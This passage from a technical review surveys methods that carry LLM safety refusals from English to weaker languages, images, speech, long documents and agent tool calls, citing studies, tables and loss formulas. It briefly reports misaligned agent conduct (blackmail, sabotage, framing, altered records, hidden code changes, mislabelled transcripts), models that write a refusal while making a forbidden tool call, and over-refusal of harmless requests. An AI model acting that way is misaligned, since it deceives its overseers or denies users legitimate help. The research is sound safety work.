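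*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) checks for excessive caution in a related method, which trains the internal pathways that languages share for safety. The trained model did not become overly cautious on XSTest and other benchmarks of harmless requests. This is encouraging for work on shared representations in general, but MLC still needs its own test.

### Which layer to match

The results above come from applying the loss at the final layer. When Bu and colleagues applied it at other depths in Qwen2.5-7B, safety and agreement between languages increased towards the later layers and levelled off near the end. MMMLU-lite scores improved when they matched middle-to-late layers but fell when they matched the last one. English MMLU scores stayed stable throughout.

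The likely reason is that the last layer has to prepare a word in a particular language. Matching its vectors across languages affects the answer directly, which helps with refusals but also disturbs the choice of language. When the vectors are matched at a middle layer, later layers can still recover the language from the vectors of the other prompt tokens. But those layers can also use that information to treat a Swahili request differently from an English one, so the safety gain is smaller.

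The strictness of the match involves the same trade-off:

| What the loss compares | Average safety rate | MMMLU-lite |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 59.6% | 55.2 |
| Projected vectors, singular values | 95.9% | 52.7 |
| Full hidden states, singular values | 98.1% | 47.4 |
| Vectors compared pair by pair, cosine similarity | 98.1% | 45.9 |

Comparing the full hidden states, or every pair of languages, raised safety by about two points but lowered multilingual knowledge by five to seven. The projection leaves the model some room to store language elsewhere in the vector. Safety peaked at a loss weight $\lambda$ of around 0.8, but multilingual knowledge was best between 0.2 and 0.4, where it was higher than before training. A developer whose users need real answers in the weak language should probably start with a middle-to-late layer and a low weight, and use a later layer or a higher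 weight only if safety is still too low.

### LASA: reading the shared layer instead of changing it

In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for a layer where a model's representations depend more on meaning than on language. They run the same questions through the model in several languages and compute two silhouette scores at each layer. One is high if translations of the same question cluster together, and the other is high if questions in the same language cluster together. The "semantic bottleneck" is the layer where the first score exceeds the second by the most. It was layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

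At that layer, LASA trains a small classifier to tell harmful from harmless prompts in English, Chinese and Korean. When the classifier detects harm, the system puts a short written note before the answer, telling the model to refuse in the user's language. LASA then trains the model to respond properly to such notes, again only in those three languages. Like the threshold repair, LASA therefore uses a distinction the model already makes, and it doesn't pull any vectors together.

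LASA lowered Qwen's attack success rate in Swahili on MultiJail from 56% to 13%, which Yang and colleagues report as an 87% safety rate. Six other methods, trained on the same three languages, left it between 44% and 57%. On a harder test, a translated version of HarmBench, LASA lowered the Swahili rate from 86% to 25%. For Llama in Bengali on that test, LASA's rate of 17% was slightly worse than the 15% achieved by two ordinary preference methods.

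The Swahili figures are also the least certain. Human reviewers agreed with the GPT-4o judge on 80% of Swahili answers, compared with at least 95% in the other languages. Studies also report very different baselines. For Qwen2.5-7B before further training, Bu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 30.8% on MultiJail in Swahili, Yang and colleagues 56%, and the MPO team 98.1%.

Layer choice mattered here as well, but in the opposite direction. The average ASR was 8.0% with the classifier on Llama's final layer and 2.8% with it at the bottleneck. This is compatible with the MLC study because MLC forces vectors to agree, which has the most effect close to the output, while LASA only reads them and so needs a layer where vectors from different languages are already similar.

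LASA therefore depends on how well the model knows the language. Among Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the classifier's accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's general knowledge score in Swahili, then levelled off. For some languages, the model's representations may contain little that the classifier can use. Oppong and colleagues projected prompts onto the plane that best described the English ones, and found that Hausa, Twi and Amharic prompts mostly formed their own clusters instead of overlapping with the harmful English prompts. MLC could in principle create the missing overlap, but Bu and colleagues didn't test it on those three languages.

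Yang and colleagues also tested only requests that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Balani and Panda's probes lost much of their accuracy in Swahili on questions that only sound dangerous, and LASA's classifier may have the same weakness. A false alarm could make the model refuse a harmless request, because the note tells it to refuse. LASA also has trouble with harm that the model has to infer. On prompts that hid a request behind loosely related emojis, its ASR was 11%, compared with 4% for plain ORPO.

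### Editing the weights without training

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, calculate a correction to the weights directly. They first find "safety neurons", units whose activity differs strongly between harmful and harmless prompts. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) supports the idea that a few such neurons matter across languages. Suppressing the safety neurons that languages share made models less safe in several weaker languages at once, and strengthening them helped.

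Let $X$ hold the inputs that harmful weak-language prompts send to these neurons, $W$ the neurons' weights, and $Y$ the activity that the English prompts produce. The gap to close is $D = Y - XW$. The edit $\Delta W$ minimises:

$$\lVert X\,\Delta W - D \rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert X_{\text{harmless}}\,\Delta W \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \Delta W \rVert^2$$

The first term closes the gap, the second keeps harmless prompts as they were, and the third keeps the edit small. This is a form of ridge regression, so it has an exact solution:

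$$\Delta W = \left(X^\top X + \gamma\, X_{\text{harmless}}^\top X_{\text{harmless}} + \lambda I\right)^{-1} X^\top D$$

Liang and colleagues then keep only the strongest directions of the edit. Keeping anywhere from 4 to 512 of them gave similar results.

Suppose a neuron has one input and a weight of 0.5. A harmful Swahili prompt gives it an input of 2, so its activity is 1, while the English version produces an activity of 3. Adding 1 to the weight would close this gap of 2, but it would also raise the activity by 1 on a harmless prompt with an input of 1. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, the formula instead adds (2 × 2)/(4 + 1) = 0.8 to the weight, which raises the Swahili activity to 2.6 and the harmless activity by 0.8. A real neuron has thousands of inputs, so the edit can often use inputs that harmless prompts barely activate.

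The table shows how many of 313 harmful prompts got an unsafe answer before and after the edit.

| Model | English | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 → 0 | 149 → 81 | 179 → 144 | 109 → 115 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 → 4 | 79 → 34 | 110 → 65 | 39 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 → 3 | 39 → 9 | 98 → 60 | 48 → 24 |

The edit helped in most cases, but Bengali stayed far from safe and Hebrew got slightly worse in both Llama models. Liang and colleagues found that lower-resource languages share fewer safety neurons with English, which may explain why correcting those neurons helps these languages less. English, which supplied the target, also became safer, most clearly in Qwen2.5-3B, where unsafe answers fell from 61 to 14. The edit must therefore be making the models more cautious in general, as well as moving other languages towards English.

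Examples meant to preserve general ability on harmless inputs were essential. Without them, Llama-3.2-1B's ASR was about the same, but its score on multilingual school maths was 11.0 rather than 18.4. The method is most attractive as a first correction that needs few resources, or as an addition to training. Combined with MPO, it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe Bengali answers to 11.

### When safety and language share a direction

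These methods all work best if a model stores "this is harmful" separately from "this is Swahili". Upadhyaya and Sikdar tested for this separation with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a few active features, each a direction from a large learned set. They picked out the features that best predicted harmful answers and those that best predicted the prompt's language, then measured how similar the directions of the two groups were.

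For Hindi, the cosine similarity was 0.52 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.54 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.04 in Gemma-2-9B at the layers where the harm features were strongest. The team then switched off the five strongest harm features in each model. Harmful answers became rarer in all three, but Llama and Qwen also used much less Hindi. Only 76% of Llama's answers and 79% of Qwen's were fully fluent, compared with 95% of Gemma's.

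Another experiment suppressed Vietnamese safety features and replaced Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. In Qwen, where the two languages' features were very similar, the share of lines in Vietnamese dropped by 61 percentage points as the model switched language, and harmful answers fell by only 4 points. In Llama, where the features had little in common, the answers stayed in Vietnamese and harmful ones fell by 6 points. Similar safety features in two languages are therefore not enough for a clean transfer if those features also encode the language.

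Restricting the change to features perpendicular to language kept the answers in Vietnamese, but lowered the relative reduction in harmful answers from 20.4% to 12.4%. So part of the safety effect came from directions that also encode language, and a developer who protects the language completely loses that part.

The overlap between safety and language may help explain the MLC results. Matching final-layer vectors lowered multilingual knowledge in Qwen, where the two overlap, and raised it in Gemma, where they mostly don't. Bu and colleagues attribute the difference to Gemma's stronger multilingual ability, and two models are too few to tell which explanation is right. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also found that in Llama and Gemma, languages share the most safety features in the middle layers, while the safety signals are strongest in later layers, so no single layer is ideal on both counts. English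 shared the least with other languages in the late layers of all three models, which makes it a less natural anchor than its safety record suggests. None of the eight languages they studied was as poorly covered as Swahili, so the overlap in such languages is unknown.

### Differences that a model should keep

Some questions ought to have different answers in different languages. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) gives the example of someone asking for the emergency number without naming a country. The language of the question is then the best clue to where the person lives, and a model that treats every translation identically may answer "911" to everyone.

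One study tested four ways of bringing languages closer together in Gemma 3 12B, using Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. It measured universal knowledge with Global-MMLU and local knowledge with BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday culture, after removing the names of countries. All four methods raised the average score on universal questions and lowered it on local ones. Middle-layer alignment, which pulls translations together and pushes unrelated sentences apart, gained the most on universal questions, at 2.3 points. Cross-lingual optimisation, a relative of DPO, gained 1.9 points on universal questions but lost 3.4 on local ones. Since that method compares answers and not hidden states, the problem isn't limited to methods that train on representations directly.

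The same loss could affect safety answers. Someone who mentions self-harm in Swahili needs a crisis line in East Africa, and advice about medicines or the police depends on local law. A benchmark that only measures whether an answer is harmful would pass one that gives an American phone number.

Han and colleagues recovered some of the local knowledge by adding a vector to the hidden states while the model was running. The vector was the average difference in hidden states between questions with and without the country's name. It worked best at layer 28 of 48, while steering towards English helped universal knowledge most at layer 20. Using both at once improved both local and universal answers. But this correction had the least effect on the models with the strongest alignment, and none of the trained models returned to the original model's lower rate of choosing American or British answers.

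## Whether the choice carries over to images, long documents and agents

A refusal is text in both English and Swahili, though the words differ. Other weak domains differ from the strong one in other ways, and a developer can copy only what the two domains share. The last column of the table follows from the four loss formulas.

| Strong and weak domain | What they share | Where pairs come from | Targets that fit |
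|---|---|---|---|
| English, Swahili | The meaning of the request | Translation | All four, with answers and token distributions in Swahili |
| Text, images | The meaning, and the answers word for word | Captions | All four |
| Text, speech | The spoken words and the answers | Transcripts | All four, if the transcript also describes the voice |
| Short text, long document | The question, the relevant passage and the answers | Cutting out the passage | All four |
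| Chat, agent | The purpose of the request | Writing each request for both settings | Representations of the request, and outputs that explain a decision; the others need comparable answers |

### Why text safety fails on images

Most vision-language models consist of an ordinary language model with an image encoder attached. A small network called a projector turns the encoder's output into vectors that the language model processes like tokens. Since the language model has usually had safety training, we might expect it to treat a harmful picture like a harmful description.

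*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that text safeguards mostly don't carry over to images. The researchers collected 20,531 pictures of subjects such as guns, knives and pornography, generated a caption for each, and asked three models to describe the harmful content. Qwen-VL-Chat responded safely to 86.9% of the captions about guns but only 5.7% of the gun pictures. Its underlying language model scored 86.4% on the same captions, so training on images had not damaged the text safeguards.

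The team located where a refusal starts by converting each layer's hidden state into token probabilities and finding the first layer where a word like "sorry" gained more probability than any other token. Hiding the harmful words from the model in these layers reduced text safety more than hiding them elsewhere. In the same layers, an image's average vector was much less similar to its caption's than their shared meaning would suggest. Adding the caption's average vector to the image's vectors there made the model considerably safer, but the added vector also carries what the caption says, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.

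Ordinary vision training had not closed this gap because it copies outputs, in this case the correct answers to questions about pictures. The model can represent a picture of a gun with any internal vector that lets it write "a gun on a table", including one that never triggers a refusal. The training data also contained few harmful pictures, so the loss rarely penalised the model for failing to refuse.

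### Pulling an image towards its caption

Xu and colleagues' method, text-guided alignment (TGA), adds a loss on hidden states. For each training image, one model writes a caption and another retrieves a loosely related text from a large collection. TGA gives the retrieved text to the student together with the image, as a rough guide. Let $c_I$ be the cosine similarity between the average vectors of the image and the caption, and $c_R$ the similarity between those of the retrieved text and the caption. At each layer, the loss is:

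$$L = -c_I + \log\left(1 + e^{-(c_I - c_R)}\right)$$

The first term pulls the image towards its caption. The second is large when the image is less similar to the caption than the retrieved text is. If the image's similarity $c_I$ is 0.4 and the retrieved text's similarity $c_R$ is 0.7, the loss is −0.40 + 0.85 = 0.45. Raising $c_I$ to 0.8 lowers the loss to −0.80 + 0.64 = −0.16. No gradient flows through the caption's vector, so each step moves the image towards the text, not the reverse. Training also keeps the usual output loss.

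Averaged over seven subjects, TGA gave safe responses to 21.2% of the harmful pictures, compared with 0.9% for LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model, Mistral-7B. A method that unlearns harmful text reached 13.5%. TGA scored about the same as standard training on ordinary vision tasks. Its safety rate is poor in absolute terms, but it is nearly two-thirds of the 33.8% that Mistral itself achieved on the captions. The test also counts a refusal to describe alcohol or cigarettes as a success, although describing a glass of beer is normally harmless, so some of the gain may be over-refusal.

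### Where image safety stands in 2026

Newer models refuse more harmful image requests, but a gap with typed requests remains. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 972 harmful requests as typed text and as text combined with an image.

| Model | Typed requests refused | Image requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% |
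| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% |

Misunderstanding the pictures explains little of the open models' failure to refuse, since about 92% of their answers in those cases at least partly addressed the harmful request.

MMAligner then computed a safety direction from typed requests and pushed the hidden states of harmless image requests along it. The four open models refused 68% to 92% of these requests. Equally large pushes in the opposite or a perpendicular direction led to refusals at most 18% of the time. So the refusal mechanism also works with images, but harmful image requests often fail to trigger it. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful typed requests passed the refusal threshold, compared with 43% of harmful image requests. This resembles the shifted scores that Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages.

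The repair is narrower than TGA because it doesn't try to match an image to its caption in every respect. To find the threshold for images, the team pushed 20 harmless image requests along the direction until the model refused each one, and took the median distance. Training then moves harmful image requests past that threshold, discourages moving them much further, and keeps harmless ones in place. Refusals of harmful image requests rose to 99% on average, with less than a 2% loss in general ability. None of the four models had refused harmful typed requests that often, so training made them more cautious with images than they had been with text.

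Steering a model to refuse harmful images can easily affect how it responds to harmless ones. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) used refusal directions derived from text to steer models without retraining, which raised refusals of video jailbreaks by 59.4% in Qwen3-VL. But it warns that a harmless image can lie partly along the refusal direction merely because it is an image. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found it hard to adjust the strongest refusal direction so that the model still answered harmless requests. Its method instead uses directions from slightly earlier layers, which seem to make the model assess the risk before it decides whether to refuse.

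### Text-only teachers for models that see

Token distributions can also be copied, since the answers to typed and pictured requests use the same tokens. A text-only teacher can't see the picture, so *H-OPD* (2026) gives it a written description that lets it score the student's tokens. That work concerns reasoning, not safety. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) applies self-distillation to cases where the picture and the request are dangerous only in combination. The teacher is given an interpretation of the user's intent, but the student isn't. If that interpretation is wrong, the student systematically learns the wrong boundary, much as a mistranslated question misleads the teacher in Qin and colleagues' method.

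*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a text-only teacher to make a model's safety on images last longer. The teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, is a small model whose original training data included refusals and safer rewrites of harmful web pages. The student, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had already learned from a labelled image dataset to refuse harmful pictures. It was then trained on text it had generated itself, using the teacher's token probabilities, while an output loss on image data preserved its vision skills. Before any further training, its attack success rate (ASR) was 0% with or without the teacher. After both versions were trained on ordinary science questions with pictures, the ASR was 8.8% with the teacher and 33.3% without. The teacher therefore made the refusals last longer, but the model may have learned the refusals themselves from the image data.

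In text-only experiments, Shang and colleagues also compared on-policy and off-policy distillation from this teacher. Right after distillation, both students had an average ASR below 0.5%. The difference appeared only after later training on school maths, when ASR reached 5.2% for the on-policy student and 15.5% for the off-policy student. The cause is uncertain because the two versions also used different losses, reverse KL for on-policy and forward KL for off-policy.

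The teacher and student don't have to share a vocabulary. For students from the Llama family, Shang and colleagues used GOLD, a method that lines up groups of tokens spelling the same text. It then compares the probabilities of tokens that appear in both vocabularies, and compares sorted lists of probabilities for the rest. After the maths training, Llama-3.2-3B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 11.6%, compared with 18.7% after ordinary safety training. Pairing tokens by position instead of using GOLD gave 23.6%.

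### Speech

*VoxSafeBench* (2026) tested models on matched text and audio. The models refused harmful requests about as often in either form, but they failed much more often when the risk came from the speaker or the scene rather than the words. For example, a question about medicine doses may need a different answer if the voice is a child's.

A plain transcript leaves out the voice, and with it the cue that the speaker is a child. A student that copied a teacher's response to the transcript would learn to ignore that cue. *VoxSafeBench* includes text versions that state the cue in words, and a developer could show similar ones to the teacher. This would help if the student misses the cue or fails to act on it. *VoxSafeBench* also reports cases where models didn't know the right response at all, and in those cases the text responses wouldn't be worth copying.

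Text isn't always the safer domain. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Phi4 gave more toxic answers to audio than to text, while Qwen2 did the opposite, though the differences were small. So the developer has to measure which domain is stronger for each model.

### Long documents

The answer to a question about a long document often depends on one passage. The same answer is then correct whether the model reads that passage or the whole document, so a developer can compare the probability of that exact answer in both cases without translating it.

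Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongPO*, used this to build preference pairs without human labels:

1. Take a document of at least 64,000 tokens and cut out a chunk of up to 32,000.
2. Have the model write a question about the chunk.
3. Have it answer after reading only the chunk, and again after reading the whole document. The first answer becomes the preferred one and the second the dispreferred one.
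4. Train the model on the whole document with a variant of DPO.

The variant changes what the model's margin is compared with. Let $m_{\text{long}}$ be the margin of the model in training after it reads the whole document, and $m_{\text{short}}$ the margin of the frozen original after it reads only the chunk. Leaving out an extra output loss, LongPO's loss for one pair is:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_{\text{long}} - m_{\text{short}})\big)$$

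Ordinary DPO would subtract the frozen model's margin on the whole document, which reflects the behaviour that needs fixing. LongPO subtracts the frozen model's margin on the chunk instead. Suppose the frozen model's margin is −10 with the whole document and 20 with the chunk, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Once training has raised the long-document margin to 20, DPO's gradient weight has fallen to 5% of its maximum, while LongPO's is still at 50%. Unlike MPO, LongPO keeps raising the long-document margin after it equals the frozen model's margin on the chunk.

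LongPO raised Mistral-7B's average score on ∞Bench, whose texts exceed 100,000 tokens, from 13.8 to 39.3. With the same data, DPO reached 25.6 and fine-tuning on the preferred answers reached 30.0. LongPO also preserved the model's short-text ability, while models trained with the other two methods lost 10 to 20 points on most short tests. Fine-tuning preserved this ability too when Chen and colleagues added the short-context constraint, so the constraint is probably responsible.

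Sun, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SoLoPO*, split the task in two. The model learns preferences from short texts only, and a second term makes the preferred answer equally likely after the long text:

$$L = L_{\text{preference}}(\text{short}) + \alpha\,\big|\log p(y^+ \mid \text{short}) - \log p(y^+ \mid \text{long})\big|$$

(This is the DPO version, without constants.) Sun and colleagues prove that a loss of this kind puts an upper limit on the preference loss for long texts, assuming that extra irrelevant text never makes it easier to tell the better answer from the worse one.

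The second term fixes the probability of the preferred answer, which a margin alone does not determine. Matching the dispreferred answer as well gave worse results, perhaps because a reply such as "No answer" depends little on the passage. Copying a single log-probability makes sense here because both sides contain the same answer, whereas MPO works with translations.

The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of questions about documents. The training texts averaged 1,100 tokens in the short version and 7,500 in the long one.

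| Training | LongBench | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 44.0 |
| DPO on short pairs | 43.2 | 56.6 |
| DPO on long pairs | 46.9 | 62.2 |
| LongPO, on the same data as SoLoPO | 43.7 | 52.2 |
| SoLoPO with DPO | 47.8 | 62.8 |
| SoLoPO with SimPO | 48.4 | 63.9 |
| SoLoPO with ORPO | 49.5 | 65.1 |

With DPO, SoLoPO was barely better than training on long pairs directly, but it cut training time by 52% on 9,000-token texts. SoLoPO also checked its preferred answers against known correct ones, which LongPO doesn't do. Average scores on short tests stayed within half a point of the original.

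These experiments measured question answering and instruction following, so they support copying from short to long texts in general but don't show that refusals transfer. The method also needs a passage that contains everything relevant, and there is no such passage when the task is to translate a whole book or when a harmful plan is scattered through a document in innocent-looking pieces.

### From chat refusals to tool calls

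An agent responds partly through *tool calls*, structured commands with a function name and arguments, which might transfer money or open a patient's file. A chat refusal contains no tool call to copy, and the harmful alternative in chat is an explanation, not a command. The required format also determines much of a command's text, so a model gives those tokens a high probability regardless of its preferences. The average margin per token would therefore be a poor measure of safety.

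Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how well refusals in chat carry over to tool use. They wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and had a program check every tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as bypassing an approval. Of the harmful requests a model had refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe call once it had tools. The table gives this rate by the instructions the models received. The last column comes from a separate experiment on the models' hidden states.

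| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after chat refusal, neutral instructions | The same, with safety reminders | Unsafe calls prevented by restoring the refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 63% | 39% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 25% | 23% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 37% | 11% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 8% | 4% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 25% | 3% | 90% |

Under neutral instructions, Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, which makes it look safest, but every one of those calls was unsafe. Safety reminders helped all five models and nearly closed the gap for Gemma.

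The tool versions of the requests also named specific tools, so wording may account for part of the gap. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) kept the prompts identical and still found many more violations when tools were available. Some models wrote a refusal while making the forbidden call, which a test that checks only the model's text would count as safe. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) introduces a benchmark to detect such cases.

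The internal cause is only partly the same as for images. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found that the agent format weakened the refusal-related signal in hidden states along with the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues saw the signal weaken in four of their five models. But restoring it to its chat level prevented only a minority of unsafe calls, except in Gemma, and it worked mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. At least 80% of the calls the models still made were unsafe. In Mistral and Llama, strengthening the signal enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of harmless ones. The signal seems to control whether a model acts more than how safely it acts, so copying a chat representation is unlikely to be enough.

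One alternative is to put the teacher in the same setting as the student. *StepSafe* (2026) trains a model to judge at each step whether to intervene. The teacher receives the same steps as the student, plus the correct verdict and the evidence for it, and supplies token probabilities for the student's own text, so the tokens match. But a teacher given the verdict may just repeat it. This is the suspected fault in Qin and colleagues' run with a finished refusal.

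### Training on reasons

The clearest evidence that chat training can improve agents comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used staged situations in which Claude, acting as an agent, could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They compared several sets of written answers for fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4.

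| Training data | Size | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Chat advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The second and third rows show Claude behaving well in situations much like the test. To get the reasoning, the team gave Claude extra instructions about honesty, rules and human oversight while it wrote the answers, then removed those instructions before training. This is self-distillation with outputs as the target. The reasoning was part of the visible answer, not a hidden chain of thought.

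In the advice data, a user described an ethical problem and Claude explained what to do and why. Claude had no tools and no decisions of its own to make. In a final step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the values Claude should have. Without that step, misaligned actions rose to 19%, so switching to advice was not enough, and most of the improvement came from the quality of the reasons.

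This seems to contradict the o1-mini experiment, where long discussions in the training data may have made students less safe. But o1-mini's discussions often gave facts about the harmful topic, while Claude's explained the choice between right and wrong actions. The models also differ greatly in ability.

Anthropic found a related effect in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). It first trained models on documents that gave different explanations for the same cheese preferences, then fine-tuned them on identical examples of those preferences. The models then expressed different values about art, transport and politics. Models can therefore learn different values from the same outputs, depending on the reasons they associate with those outputs.

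Kutasov and colleagues also added tool definitions and more varied instructions to the ordinary chat exercises they used for safety training with reinforcement learning, although the tools were of no use for the requests. Claude improved slightly faster on the agent tests. A developer whose safety data consists entirely of chat could make the same addition with little effort.

None of this shows that reasons would close the gap Gupta and colleagues measured, because their benchmark tests whether a model carries out a user's harmful request, while Anthropic's situations test whether Claude chooses a harmful action to reach its own goal. Good results on familiar tests can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on situations similar to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone on that test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Later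 case studies on Anthropic's research blog describe agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript, none of which the original blackmail tests covered.

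## Keeping the strong domain as it was

A transfer can narrow the gap between two domains by making the strong one worse. As a comparison for their MLC loss, Bu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with SDRRL, which copies a model's own translated English answers. Before training, the model's safety rates in ten languages ranged from 6% in Swahili to 96% in Chinese, and afterwards they ranged from 57% to 77%. For the average prompt, the share of language pairs whose answers were equally safe rose from 50% to 84%. But the safety rate in English fell from 93.3% to 57.2%, the lowest of the ten.

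"Preserving alignment" can therefore mean that the weak domain comes to match the strong one, or that the strong domain keeps the behaviour it had. Comparing the two domains after training tests the first, and comparing the strong domain with its own earlier results tests the second. Here SDRRL did well at matching the domains but very badly at keeping English as it was.

### What MPO's penalty protects

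Besides matching margins, MPO penalises changes to the hidden state of each English prompt's last token. Zhao and colleagues tested MPO without this penalty, and also with a KL penalty in its place, which keeps token probabilities close to the reference model's. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version | English ASR | Average ASR | English MT-Bench | Average MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
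| Before training | 14.60% | 31.91% | 7.31 | 5.17 |
| MPO | 2.22% | 5.98% | 7.25 | 5.25 |
| No penalty | 2.23% | 4.87% | 7.19 | 4.86 |
| KL penalty instead | 14.60% | 42.06% | 7.41 | 5.32 |

Removing the penalty lowered the average MT-Bench score from 5.25 to 4.86. Almost none of that loss was in English, the language whose hidden states the penalty holds in place. The score fell by 0.85 points in Japanese, 0.65 in Bengali and 0.59 in Arabic. This is probably because all languages share the same weights, so limiting how far the English vectors can move also limits how much training can disturb everything else. However, the average ASR was about one point higher with the penalty than without it.

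The penalty did not keep English behaviour unchanged. English ASR fell from 14.60% to about 2.2% with or without it. The penalty applies to only one vector per prompt, while the answer also depends on the vectors of the other tokens. It also only discourages movement, so training can still move the penalised vector if doing so lowers the margin loss by more than it raises the penalty.

The change here was an improvement, but the same penalty may not prevent English safety from getting worse. When Qin and colleagues ran MPO on Llama-3-8B, English ASR rose from 2.5% to 5.4%. In Bu and colleagues' tests, MPO lowered the English safety rate from 93.3% to 81.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 95.6% to 89.4% for Gemma-2-9B. Both teams took the preferred answers from other models, while Zhao's team used each model's own refusals. This may explain part of the difference.

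The KL penalty kept English ASR at 14.60% and general ability slightly above its original level. But it blocked the transfer, and the average ASR ended ten points higher than before training. Swahili ASR doubled, from 37.8% to 75.9%. Zhao and colleagues say the KL penalty was too strong for the margins to align. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not why the weak languages got worse.

This doesn't rule out KL penalties in general. DPO, which has one built in, lowered Llama's average ASR to 14.7% with the same training pairs. The penalty's weight and the text it is computed on probably both matter a great deal. *SelfAug* (2025), a method for models that answer from retrieved documents, reduces forgetting by preserving the model's token distributions over the input text. On a harmful Swahili request, such a constraint would preserve how the model predicts the words of the request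 but leave it freer to change its answer.

### Freezing the teacher

In self-distillation, a developer can either freeze the teacher or update it toward the student, usually with a moving average. After each step, the teacher's weights become $(1-\alpha)$ times their old values plus $\alpha$ times the student's. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the original weights make up less than half of the teacher after 14 steps. With $\alpha = 0.01$, this takes 69 steps.

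Qin and colleagues compared several speeds for Qwen3-8B, using the on-policy version of their method. MGSM is a set of school maths problems in eleven languages.

| Teacher | MultiJail ASR | PKU-SafeRLHF ASR | MMMLU | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Student before training) | 21.7% | 22.1% | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| Frozen | 10.0% | 7.6% | 66.8 | 74.0 |
| $\alpha = 0.01$ | 12.0% | 6.7% | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| $\alpha = 0.02$ | 14.7% | 6.7% | 64.6 | 69.2 |
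| $\alpha = 0.05$ | 35.5% | 22.2% | 58.5 | 69.2 |

Slow updates slightly improved safety on PKU-SafeRLHF but made the other three results worse. With the fastest updates, the student was less safe on MultiJail than before any training. Qin and colleagues suggest that the student's weights corrupt the teacher's safeguards, and that the student then learns from a worse teacher and passes its new faults back.

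Updating the teacher during training makes sense if the teacher is supposed to improve along with the student. In a transfer, the teacher already has the behaviour worth copying, so changing it gains little. MPO showed the same weakness when Zhao and colleagues computed the English margin with the model being trained. Llama's English ASR rose from 14.6% to 56.5%, so the model became much less safe in its strong language.

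Freezing helps only if the teacher's signal is good. When Zhao's team used Bengali margins instead of English ones as the target, Llama's English ASR rose to 35.6%.

A frozen teacher also doesn't protect the student's English unless English is part of the training. Qin and colleagues included English among their four training languages, which works much like *replay*, the practice of mixing old material into new training. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that replay may require old data that is no longer available, that penalties can increase storage and computation, and that architectural changes often need special components for each task. Self-distillation partly avoids the data problem because the developer needs only English prompts and the frozen model supplies the rest. With this method and no separate penalty, Qwen2.5-7B's English knowledge score went from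 73.7 to 73.5 and its English maths score from 90.0 to 92.4.

### Losses from copying outputs

Copying outputs has done some of the worst damage to strong domains. In the o1-mini experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested the students on GSM8K, a set of English maths problems, before and after training. They repeated the test after training on only the plain refusals.

| Student | Before | All answers | Plain refusals only |
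|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

All three students got worse at maths. Removing the borderline answers had made Llama and Qwen safer than they were before training, but it did little to restore their maths ability, so the safety damage and the maths damage seem to have different causes. The training set consisted of harmful prompts and o1-mini's answers to them, so the loss did not reward students for staying good at maths.

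SDRRL did much more damage in Bu and colleagues' tests. Qwen's score on MMLU, the English knowledge test, fell from 76.37 to 31.57 (guessing would give about 25). Gemma's MMLU score fell from 74.34 to 51.90, and its English safety rate fell from 95.6% to 51.1%.

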